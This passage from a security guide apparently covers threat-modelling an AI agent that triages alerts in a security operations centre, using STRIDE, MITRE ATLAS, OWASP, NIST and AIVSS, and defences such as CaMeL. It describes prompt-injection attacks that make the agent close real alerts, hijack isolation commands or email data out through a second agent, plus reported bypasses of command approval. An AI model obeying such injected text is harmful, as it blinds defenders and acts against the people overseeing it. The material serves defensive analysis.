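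The attacker chose the attachment's name, and flows 1 to 4 carry it into the model's prompt. If the model then orders an isolation, text from the least trusted part of the diagram has influenced the most powerful command in it, with only a language model in between. The diagram shows this path, which someone who looked at the SIEM, the tool and the EDR separately could easily miss.

Flows that a team leaves out of its diagram are a bigger problem than flows it draws badly. The tokens in Splunk's internal log, for example, travelled along a flow that few customers would have thought to include. Saved lessons, old tickets, software updates and the vendor's support access are also easy to leave out. The team should work from the tool's actual settings and permissions rather than a sales brochure, so that it finds access such as write permissions granted during a trial.

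### What to protect, and from whom

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, sets out a taxonomy of attacks that helps with the next two steps. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the property the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), by the attacker's access, and by what the attacker knows about how the model learns.

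The example firm can use the three properties to quickly list what it must protect. Availability covers the machines the tool could isolate and the tool itself, since three analysts cannot replace it during an outage. Integrity covers the tool's verdicts, the detection rules and the evidence on the machines under investigation. Privacy covers the logs, the network details and the records of open incidents. The service account belongs under all three, because anyone who stole it could isolate machines, close alerts or read data.

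The firm then considers who might attack and what they could reach. An outsider can send emails and web requests but usually cannot see the tool's answers. An intruder on one laptop can also change files, settings and log records there. Someone with an analyst's login can question the tool, read tickets and perhaps save false lessons. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, may be able to change the tool itself. The firm should also include a case with no attacker, or it will overlook harm the tool could do by mistake.

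### Asking what could go wrong at each boundary

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives the team six kinds of threat to consider. The order to isolate a machine (flow 5) shows how it works:

- **Spoofing:** a thief uses the tool's service account to send the order.
- **Tampering:** someone changes the name of the machine in the order.
- **Repudiation:** the log names only the service account, so nobody can prove who gave the order.
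- **Information disclosure:** the EDR's reply reveals details of the machine to someone who should not have them.
- **Denial of service:** the order cuts off a server that checks staff logins.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an intruder with access to one laptop gets the tool to act on another.

These questions work well for flow 5 because an order to the EDR is ordinary software traffic. They work less well for flow 3, where the attacker's text enters the tool. The log record is accurate, so strictly speaking nobody has tampered with it, and the SIEM that sends it is genuine. A team could therefore go through all six letters and conclude that the flow is sound.

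*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which examines an agent that monitors a network, argues that neither STRIDE nor OWASP's lists can follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. It instead uses MAESTRO, which goes through an agent system layer by layer. The criticism seems fair for slow attacks. If the tool saves an intruder's text from flow 3 as a lesson in March, the harm may not appear until June, when a team checking one flow at a time would see nothing wrong with the new alert.

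The table gives five threats that the example firm might record after going through the whole diagram.

| Threat | Where it enters | Access needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text closes a real alert | Flow 3, in the alert or a search result | The ability to send an email or web request that the firm logs | Nobody investigates the intrusion |
| An intruder hijacks a command | Flow 3, with the damage at flow 5 | The ability to write something the agent will read, such as a setting on one laptop | The agent runs the intruder's program or isolates a healthy server |
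| Malware evades the detector | Flow 1 | A suitably altered file, and ideally a copy of the product to practise on | The detector raises no alert, so the tool has nothing to examine |
| The tool wrongly isolates a machine | Flow 5 | None | Staff or customers lose a service |
| The tool exposes data | Flows 4 and 6 | A stolen token, a breach at the provider or permission to read tickets | Outsiders learn about staff, the network or open incidents |

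A diagram that started at the SIEM would have left out evasion. The table also combines several kinds of data exposure that the firm may later want to separate, because a breach at the provider and a ticket visible to too many people both expose data but otherwise have little in common.

Each threat needs an owner who can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers, deployers, tool suppliers and users control different layers of an agent system. The example firm cannot retrain the provider's model to resist false log entries, but it can decide what the tool's service account may do.

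### Checking the list against known attacks

A team that has never seen an attack on an AI tool may not think of one, even with a good diagram. Public catalogues of attacks can fill some of these gaps, so it makes sense to use them after the team's first attempt to list the threats.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes one list of ten risks for language-model applications and another for agents. The current list for language models, from 2025, includes prompt injection (LLM01) and sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), and the current list for agents, from 2026, includes goal hijack (ASI01) and unexpected code execution (ASI05) (*MCP-38*, 2026). The lists are short enough to check in a meeting, but the categories are broad. *MCP-38* notes that a tool which changes its behaviour after a customer has approved it fits several of the agent categories but none precisely.

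A threat's label is also little help in choosing a defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found documented attacks that shared an OWASP label but needed entirely different defences. At the example firm, a false note in a web request and a false lesson in the tool's memory could both count as prompt injection. Marking log fields as untrusted might help with the note but would do nothing about a lesson that the tool already trusts.

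MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a more detailed catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, and includes case studies. A team can use it to break down a threat such as "someone misleads the agent" into a sequence of steps to test. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent this way and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers depended on. A firm that found such a step in its own diagram could block several attacks at once.

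Not everything in ATLAS comes from real intrusions. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue grades the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. The catalogue also grows quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), 84 in the version from that November.

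The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of systems that coordinate agents. Any catalogue of known attacks has the first limitation. The gaps in coverage may now be smaller, because MITRE has since described an expansion of more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with monthly releases and more material on agents.

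NIST is also revising its taxonomy, whose 2025 edition treats the security of agents as one topic within generative AI. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026). NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and their mitigations. The draft has a new index of those attacks, so a team can cite an entry in its threat model and more easily compare findings with a vendor or auditor. The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", so a search for "AI" may miss relevant passages. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December and may change the entries, so a firm that cites them should record which edition it used.

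### One threat in all four

One example is the hijacked command, in which a misleading description of a start-up program leads the agent to run the intruder's program. The table shows where this threat would fall in each source.

| Source | Where the threat falls | What the source adds |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege, and spoofing if the text claims to come from an administrator | A comparison between the intruder's access and the tool's |
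| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, with its newer techniques for agents | Earlier cases to copy in a test |
| OWASP lists | Prompt injection and excessive agency in one list; goal hijack, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution in the other | A reminder that the agent's permissions are part of the problem |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, and attacks on agents | What the attacker must control, with known defences and their limits |

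All four can describe this threat, and OWASP's lists alone cover it in five places. The firm should still record it once and attach the labels to that entry. Otherwise, a single weakness could look like five when the firm decides what to fix first.

The firm's team has to learn from its own diagram that the agent reads the descriptions of start-up programs and that the agent's account can reach every laptop, because none of the four includes these facts.

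The sources overlap less on the other threats. Evading an ordinary malware detector is a central topic in NIST's taxonomy, but OWASP's list for language models has no category for it. Wrongful isolation that no attacker caused fits poorly in ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, since both classify attacks. It could fall under denial of service in STRIDE or excessive agency in OWASP's list, but only if the team considers that its own tool may be the cause.

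### How many threats the methods miss

No published study seems to have compared all four sources on a SOC tool. The nearest comparisons cover other systems and suggest that a team should expect gaps.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to the system that reads customers' emails. They checked the results against the nine relevant categories in OWASP's list for language models. The method based on STRIDE found threats in three categories but missed prompt injection, even though the system's purpose was to process text from outsiders. The other two each found threats in four categories, including prompt injection.

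Using all three methods together would still have covered only those four categories. None found a threat involving the supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaked system prompts or misinformation. Missing excessive agency would be particularly serious for a SOC agent. However, the study covered only one system, and OWASP's list is only a rough guide to what could go wrong.

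Seven of the company's developers reviewed the results, and the team learned from them even though the method was incomplete. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program in which a language model carries out a STRIDE analysis, on five versions of the system. STRIDE-GPT fully identified 19 of the threats, partly identified 13 and missed 16, and it found none that were not already on the list. Two outside specialists agreed that the 16 missed threats were real and not duplicates.

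STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven threats to accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories, so having a category for a threat does not ensure that an analysis will find it. The test may be a little unfair to STRIDE, because Aviv and colleagues wrote the list of threats used as the standard, and human analysts who knew the system might have done better than a language model working from a description.

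Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%. This appears to be a share of the maximum points on a scale from one to three, so a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%, and 65.3% would not mean that OWASP covers two-thirds of the threats. The researchers also drafted their list of threats with generative AI, so I would use the result only as weak evidence that OWASP's material on agents is a good place to start.

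Older studies of STRIDE on conventional software are of limited help because they mostly did not measure how complete the lists of threats were. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using ordinary STRIDE documented 27 threats and a team using a variant documented 13, but about half of the 27 lacked enough detail. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared examining each element of a diagram with examining each interaction, but did not count the threats that participants missed. The length of a list of threats is not evidence that it is complete.

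### Finding threats by attacking the tool

In adversarial testing, people or programs attack the tool under controlled conditions. This can reveal threats that a data-flow diagram misses, because the diagram shows which text can reach the model but not what the model will do with it. In Nakajima's forensic tests, for example, whether an attack worked could depend on the analyst's wording. The data flows stayed the same, so studying a diagram would not have revealed the difference.

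Testing can also show that a safeguard in the diagram is weaker than it looks. IBM's researchers bypassed both the list of approved commands and the human approval, which would have looked like solid protection on a diagram.

Aviv and colleagues measured what testing adds. They built a scanner with three parts: one checks code and settings, one looks for mismatches in what the system's components expect, and one attacks a test copy. They tried it on 18 weaknesses across four versions of the payment system. The check of code and settings reliably found ten. The attacks found only four, two of them in every run, but one of those two was never found by either of the other parts. The scanner as a whole missed four weaknesses.

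Test attacks are a useful addition to a design review but a poor substitute for one. Aviv and colleagues recommend using them to find flaws in a model's reasoning, and checking code and settings to find problems with suppliers, encryption and stored data. Their attack program could test only the threats for which they had prepared a procedure, so a skilled person might have found more.

The example firm could run a test with a copy of the SIEM, recorded alerts and a stand-in for the EDR that logs isolation orders without carrying them out. It should first confirm that the test network has no route to live systems, since Anthropic's models attacked real companies after a mistake of that kind. The testers would then run the alerts unchanged to learn how often the tool makes mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it. Next, they would put misleading text in every field the diagram marks as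 writable by an outsider, and vary the analysts' requests.

The number of attempts matters, because a tool that resisted all 50 attempts with one kind of text could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. The firm would also want a person to look for new attacks. Ready-made attacks should become easier to obtain. MITRE (2026) describes scenarios for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release the code.

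The team should update the diagram with whatever the testers find. If the testers discover that the agent reads the raw version of a ticket while analysts see a simplified one, the team should add this new flow and ask the same questions about it.

The firm also has to repeat this work when the model, the prompt, a connector or the tool's permissions change. Some of these changes will come from suppliers, as with Claude Code's switch to auto mode. NIST (2026) uses a mathematical proof to support a related argument for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

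## Ranking the threats

The example firm has listed five threats but has too few staff to deal with them all at once. Two of them, injected text that closes alerts and a hijacked command, are hard to compare. Attackers might try to close alerts several times a week, and each success would do modest damage. They might try to hijack a command only twice a year, but one success could shut down much of the firm.

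Security teams have several ways to rank such threats. The methods can give different answers because they measure different things.

| Method | What it ranks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-impact grid | Threats, by rough bands for how often they succeed and how much harm they do | A score from 1 to 25 |
| Severity score (CVSS or AIVSS) | Flaws, by how easily an attacker could use them and what the attacker could then do | A score from 0 to 10 |
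| Expected annual loss | Threats, by their average cost per year | An amount of money |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Security goals, by how soon an organisation should work on them | A priority from 1 to 3 |

### A grid of likelihood and impact

To use a grid, a team gives each threat one score for likelihood and another for impact, usually from 1 to 5, and multiplies them. The scores mean little unless the team first agrees what each number stands for. The example firm might choose these bands:

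| Score | Likelihood: successes per year | Impact: loss from each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 0.1 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 3 to 10 | $1 million to $3 million |
| 5 | More than 10 | More than $3 million |

Suppose attackers try 200 times a year to close alerts with injected text, 15% of attempts succeed and each success costs the firm $20,000. That makes 30 successes a year, so the threat scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Suppose they also try to hijack a command twice a year, with a 10% chance of success each time and a loss of $5 million per success. That makes an average of one success every five years, so this threat scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

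The 15% figure comes from the log study, where text with false claims of authority hid that share of malicious entries even when the assistant had a warning about untrusted fields. All the other figures are assumptions.

Both threats score 10, so the team can't tell from the grid which to tackle first. The firm could complete the grid in an afternoon, and people outside the security team could help, because nobody has to supply an exact figure.

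### Severity scores: CVSS and AIVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something for it to work. Other questions cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system. The current version, 4.0, has separate questions about damage to other systems that the attacker could reach through the flawed one. OWASP considers these questions particularly important for agents, because a compromised agent can affect whatever its tools can reach.

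Version 4.0 uses a table of scores instead of a short formula. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them and gave each group a score. A calculator looks up the right group and adjusts its score for the exact answers.

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, wherever it occurs. It does not include how often anyone attacks the example firm or what an hour without its login server would cost.

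OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP's example is a database flaw. It is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the records, interpret them and email them to a competitor. The latest version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It uses two formulas:

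uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of ten marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless the assessor has reason to choose other values.

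The table shows how an assessor might mark the example firm's tool, assuming that it isolates machines without approval and saves lessons.

| Factor | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It acts on live systems without approval |
| Tools | 1 | It can run commands on every laptop and isolate any machine |
| Natural language | 1 | Text decides which tool it uses |
| Context | 1 | Logs from the whole firm shape its decisions |
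| Unpredictability | 0.5 | The same alert can get different answers, within limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not all of its reasons |
| Memory | 1 | It keeps lessons from one alert to the next |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses one service account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Its configuration is fixed |
| **Total** | **6** | |

Suppose the assessor gives injected text that closes alerts a CVSS score of 5.0 and the hijacked command 7.0. Again, these scores are assumptions. With the recommended multipliers, the results are:

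| Threat | CVSS score | Uplift | AIVSS | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text closes alerts | 5.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | High |
| Hijacked command | 7.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | High |

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above as Critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so the two threats again rank equally. On CVSS alone, injected text would have rated Medium and the hijacked command High.

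AIVSS is more useful for comparing different agents than for ranking the threats to one agent. If two flaws have the same marks and multipliers, the formula narrows the gap between their CVSS scores but cannot reverse their order. The order can change only if the marks, the maturity of the attacks or the safeguards differ.

The firm can still learn from comparing the two scores. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. Most of the danger in that case comes from the agent's powers, so patching the flaw alone would not help much.

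A small disagreement over scoring can change a threat's severity rating. OWASP gives full marks for self-modification to an agent that can "generate/execute code", and the firm's tool arguably does so whenever it runs a command. Changing that mark from 0 to 1 raises the hijacked command's score from 8.7 to 9.0, which is Critical.

The mitigation factor matters even more. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, or Medium, however much damage the flaw could do. A team under pressure to deploy a tool would have a reason to call its safeguards strong. But OWASP requires evidence that strong safeguards work under realistic conditions, and says it will adjust the provisional 0.67 figure as organisations report their experience.

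Neither system can rank every threat on the firm's list. If the tool isolates a healthy server because it misjudged an alert, there is no attack for CVSS to score.

### Expected annual loss

The third method puts a price on each threat:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss from each success

| Threat | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss from each success | Expected annual loss |
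|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text closes alerts | 200 | 15% | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Hijacked command | 2 | 10% | $5 million | $1,000,000 |

This breaks the tie and puts the hijacked command first. But if only 1% of attempts to hijack a command succeeded, its expected loss would fall to $100,000 and the order would reverse. At 6%, the expected losses from the two threats would be equal. To rank them, the firm therefore only needs to know whether the success rate is above or below 6%.

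The method also works for mistakes that no attacker caused. The firm replaces the number of attempts and the chance of success with the number of mistakes. If the tool wrongly isolated two laptops a day, at an assumed cost of $500 each, the expected loss would be $365,000 a year.

Stating risks in money also makes it easier to compare an AI tool's risks with the firm's other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how to use registers of technology risks as input to a profile of enterprise-wide risks. A finance director can weigh $1 million a year against the expected cost of a warehouse fire, but would struggle to do so with an AIVSS score of 8.7.

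But an average doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. If the attempts are independent, the firm has a 19% chance of a hijacked command in any year. In most years it would lose nothing to hijacked commands, but in a bad year it would lose $5 million or even $10 million. Injected text would cost it between about $400,000 and $800,000 in nearly every year. A large bank might reasonably care only about the averages, but a small firm that could not survive a $5 million loss should rank the hijacked command first even if that threat had the lower expected loss.

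The two losses may also overlap, because an intruder could use injected text to close the alert that would have revealed a hijacked command. Adding the losses to get $1.6 million might therefore count the same intrusion twice.

### What injection would do to triage

The firm may also want to express a threat's effect in terms its analysts use every day, such as the number of real alerts missed. Without an attack, the tool misses 2.5 of the 50 real alerts a day and flags the other 47.5. If every real alert carries injected text, and that text makes the tool close 15% of the alerts it would otherwise have flagged, the tool misses another 7.1, for a total of about 9.6 a day.

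| Per day | Without injection | With injection in every real alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts flagged | 47.5 | 40.4 |
| Real alerts missed | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | 199 | 199 |
| Precision | 19% | 17% |

The number of missed alerts almost quadruples, but the analysts' queue shrinks only from about 247 to 239, so they would be unlikely to notice. The firm therefore cannot rely on them to report that this kind of attack has become common.

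This is close to a worst case because it assumes that intruders add such text to everything they do, and most probably don't. But the success rate could be higher than 15%. It was 68% in the log study when there was no warning about untrusted fields, and at that rate the firm would miss nearly 35 of its 50 real alerts.

### The priorities in NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's draft profile ranks the outcomes an organisation should achieve rather than what could go wrong. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that lists 106 outcomes, such as managing the logins of users, services and hardware. The framework groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

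Megas and colleagues consider each outcome in the profile's three areas: protecting AI systems, including their data and suppliers ("Secure"), using AI in cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

Each outcome gets a proposed priority in each area:

- **1 (High):** among the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should typically address immediately if it has the resources.
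- **2 (Moderate):** the next outcomes to address.
- **3 (Foundational):** generally important, but perhaps less urgent.

Foundational outcomes are still important, and the numbers do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. The table shows two outcomes with their advice for Defend.

| Outcome | Advice for Defend | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual duties (GV.OC-03) | AI tools should handle logs and sensitive data in line with privacy duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
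| The organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on (GV.OC-05) | Identify which defences rely on AI, and use human checks and confidence thresholds to protect their actions from manipulation and error | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The advice under GV.OC-05 applies directly to both injected text and hijacked commands. But the firm's tool falls under both Secure and Defend, which rank that advice differently. The Secure column puts GV.OC-05 ahead of legal duties, and the Defend column reverses that order, so the firm has to decide which column to follow. Neither column reflects how many attacks the firm faces or what they would cost.

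Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting the priorities is "a subjective exercise" based on expert knowledge and observations in the field, and say that an organisation may need to raise or lower them.

The priorities may not survive. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many of those about the priorities found them unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting in April, set out four options:

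- keep the three levels but define them better
- add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else
- replace the priorities with a scale for how far AI changes ordinary security practice
- remove the priorities altogether

NIST preferred to remove the priority labels. It argued that priorities vary between sectors, could conflict with those in its other profiles and might soon be out of date. It was also concerned that a security team might find it harder to get money for work it considered critical if the outcome had the lowest label.

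NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the same meeting, shows how much the choice of scale matters. One outcome concerns logins for authorised users, services and hardware. Under Defend, NIST advises giving AI defence agents their own traceable identities. Under Secure, the outcome has priority 1 on the existing scale, but an illustrative rating of "Minimal" on the proposed scale for how far AI changes ordinary practice. Both ratings can be right, because managing logins can be urgent even if AI hardly changes how to do it. But a firm that mistook one scale for the other could put the work at the wrong end of its list.

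NIST had planned to publish the next version in 2026, but no new draft seems to have followed the one of December 2025. In August it released *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which lists the profile's stability over time among the themes that participants raised in January. In mid-November, the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. A firm can use the existing draft to check its own list for gaps, but it would be unwise to base a ranking on numbers that NIST would prefer to drop.

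### Do multiplied ranks mean anything?

Critics of grids object that the scores from 1 to 5 rank the bands but don't measure the distances between them. In the firm's grid, the hijacked command scores 5 for impact and one closed alert scores 2, but the command costs 250 times as much.

The two threats therefore tie partly because of the numbers the firm chose for its impact bands. If it numbered them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, their order would not change. Injected text would still score 10, but the hijacked command would score 32.

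Multiplying ranks can also put threats in the wrong order. Suppose one threat succeeds 12 times a year and costs $12,000 each time, or $144,000 a year. It scores 5 × 2 = 10. Another succeeds twice a year and costs $900,000 each time, or $1.8 million a year. It scores only 3 × 3 = 9, although it costs more than 12 times as much.

AIVSS has a similar problem. OWASP says its scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance, and warns against averaging them. But the formula adds up ten marks that are also ranks. It gives long-term memory the same weight as the power to act without approval, and OWASP offers no measurements to show that they add equal risk. A team that follows the advice to treat scores within a severity band as equal would also rank 7.0 level with 8.9 but above 6.9.

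People who favour rough scoring usually say it is good enough for a first sort. If one threat scores 2 and another scores 20, the order is probably right, and few people would want to spend a week estimating losses to confirm it. A team can also record likelihood and loss separately instead of multiplying them. For example, it can list the hijacked command as "rare, over $3 million" and let managers decide how much they care about rare but very large losses.

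OWASP is working on something similar for AIVSS, using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An organisation follows a decision tree to reach an action instead of a score. The answers still depend on people's judgement, but people can see which answer led to the action and dispute it.

These replies justify using a grid to find the threats that need more attention, but not to choose between two threats with similar scores. For that choice, the firm would do better to estimate the losses.

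### How much can the firm know about attack rates?

Expected loss avoids the problem with ranks, but calculating it requires figures that the firm may not have. The number of attempts is probably the hardest to find. Malware with text aimed at AI analysts has appeared in the wild, but a few samples do not show how often an ordinary firm will face it. Success rates also vary between studies, from zero in Anthropic's commissioned test to 60–80% in a few trials by a skilled attacker. For the hijacked command, a success rate between 1% and 60% would mean an expected loss between $100,000 and $6 million.

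The example ranking does not need errors that large to change. The table alters one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Injected text | Hijacked command | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | Hijacked command |
| 400 injection attempts instead of 200 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | Injected text |
| 33% of injections succeed instead of 15% | $1,320,000 | $1,000,000 | Injected text |
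| One attempted hijack instead of two | $600,000 | $500,000 | Injected text |
| A hijack costs $2 million instead of $5 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Injected text |

The definition of an "attempt" can also change the ranking. The worst case for triage added 7.1 missed alerts a day, or about 2,600 a year. At $20,000 each, they would cost $52 million a year, nearly 90 times the original estimate. That figure is surely too high, because one intrusion can raise many alerts, and missing just one of them will rarely cost $20,000. A firm should count intrusions rather than alerts, and use the same unit for every threat.

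Experienced staff who rank threats by judgement rely on the same unknown numbers as the calculation, but don't write them down. An analyst who says that hijacked commands matter most must believe something about how often they happen and how much damage they do. Once the team has written those beliefs in a table, a colleague can point out that two attempts a year looks too low. This is a reason to do the calculation, although some people consider it false precision and would use judgement instead.

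A better answer to the objection is to use ranges and find out which unknowns matter. The firm can estimate losses from its own accounts by asking what a day without the login server would cost. It can search past logs for text that seems to address an AI model, although it will miss subtler attempts. It can also measure success rates on a test copy of its tool. But if 50 attempts to hijack a command all failed, that would only put the true success rate below about 6%, the rate at which the two threats tie. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

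If the estimated loss ranges of two threats still overlap after more work on the estimates, the threats should be ranked as tied. The firm can then choose between them on other grounds, such as which loss would be hardest to recover from. Threats whose losses differ by a factor of 100 will usually keep their order even if the estimates are poor.

### Attackers who change their methods

Attackers study the defences they face. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an AI-powered testing laboratory, reported in June 2026, that an attacker had built. Several AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried malicious code against different security products in test environments and reported the results. An attacker with such a laboratory can raise an attack's success rate soon after a firm has measured it.

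The number of attempts can change too. GAO also describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords in February 2026. Neither case involved an attack on a SOC's language model, but both suggest that AI makes it easier to try many attacks and keep the ones that work. If the firm made commands harder to hijack, some intruders would presumably switch to injected text. If they doubled the attempts to 400 and found wording that worked 33% of the time, the expected loss from injected text would rise from $600,000 to $2.64 million, even though the tool had not changed.

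This is a serious objection to a ranking that a firm draws up once, but it is weaker if the firm keeps the ranking up to date. The team can record the date, model version and kind of test beside each success rate, and repeat the calculation when the tool changes or the team learns of a better attack.

The firm can also give more weight to the figures that attackers find hardest to change. Attackers can rewrite injected text often, so any measured success rate can quickly become outdated. The maximum damage from a hijacked command depends largely on the permissions of the tool's account, which the firm sets. A threat that could cause a loss the firm would not survive belongs near the top of the list, even if its success rate is uncertain and every test so far has gone well.

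## Limiting the risk, and whether to deploy at all

The two threats at the top of the example firm's list need different controls. Restricting the tool's account limits the damage from a hijacked command but does not stop injected text from closing a real alert. The firm therefore needs controls at several points on an alert's path, starting where the record reaches the tool.

### Labelling the origin of each field

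Software can label each field in an alert to show who could have written it. In the alert about the employee's attachment, the EDR assigned the laptop's identifier, but an outsider chose the attachment's name. Pandey and Bhujang's labels marked every field as untrusted. Labels that distinguish between sources would give the model more useful information, because the identifier deserves much more trust than the attachment's name.

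Labels make a model less likely to follow an instruction in a log, but a false explanation can still mislead it. Labels protect better if ordinary software enforces rules based on them. For example, the firm could stop the tool from closing an alert when all the evidence it cites comes from fields that outsiders can write. A note in a web request about an approved security test would then not be enough to close the alert, even if the model accepted it. The model might still cite a genuine record that had nothing to do with the alert, so analysts would need to check some of the citations.

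### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Organisations can reduce the risk of attackers manipulating a model by limiting how much untrusted text it reads. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a search tool in which the model reads a few sample lines of a log and writes code to search the rest, so most of an attacker's text never reaches the model. But hostile text in the sample could still lead it to write code that passes the safety checks and returns plausible but wrong results.

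CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further. It develops an idea of Willison's and divides the work between two models, here called the planner and the reader:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program. It sees no logs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of each tool call without showing them to the planner.
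3. When a step requires understanding a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can refuse a tool call that breaks a policy.

At the example firm, a policy might require the machine name in every isolation order to come from the EDR's own records. If an intruder left a file recommending a "security check", the system would not run it, because the planner's program would contain no step for doing so.

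CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even when every agent runs it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted text in the applicant database asking for a copy to go to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never saw this text, but its program put the summary, which contained the planted request, into the instruction for a second agent that handled messaging. The second agent's planner treated the instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data out. A SOC product in which a triage agent writes instructions for a response agent could fail in the same way.

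The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of instructions. The researchers tested it on office tasks such as email, banking and travel, using 949 attacks on each model in each setup. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
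| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

The designs also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from an industrial asset management benchmark, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the strongest two.

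For those two models, this looks like a poor trade, because they lost about 14 points of usefulness to prevent attacks that rarely or never worked on them. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist attackers who adapt. CaMeL doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack, so it should remain more effective when attacks are worded in new ways.

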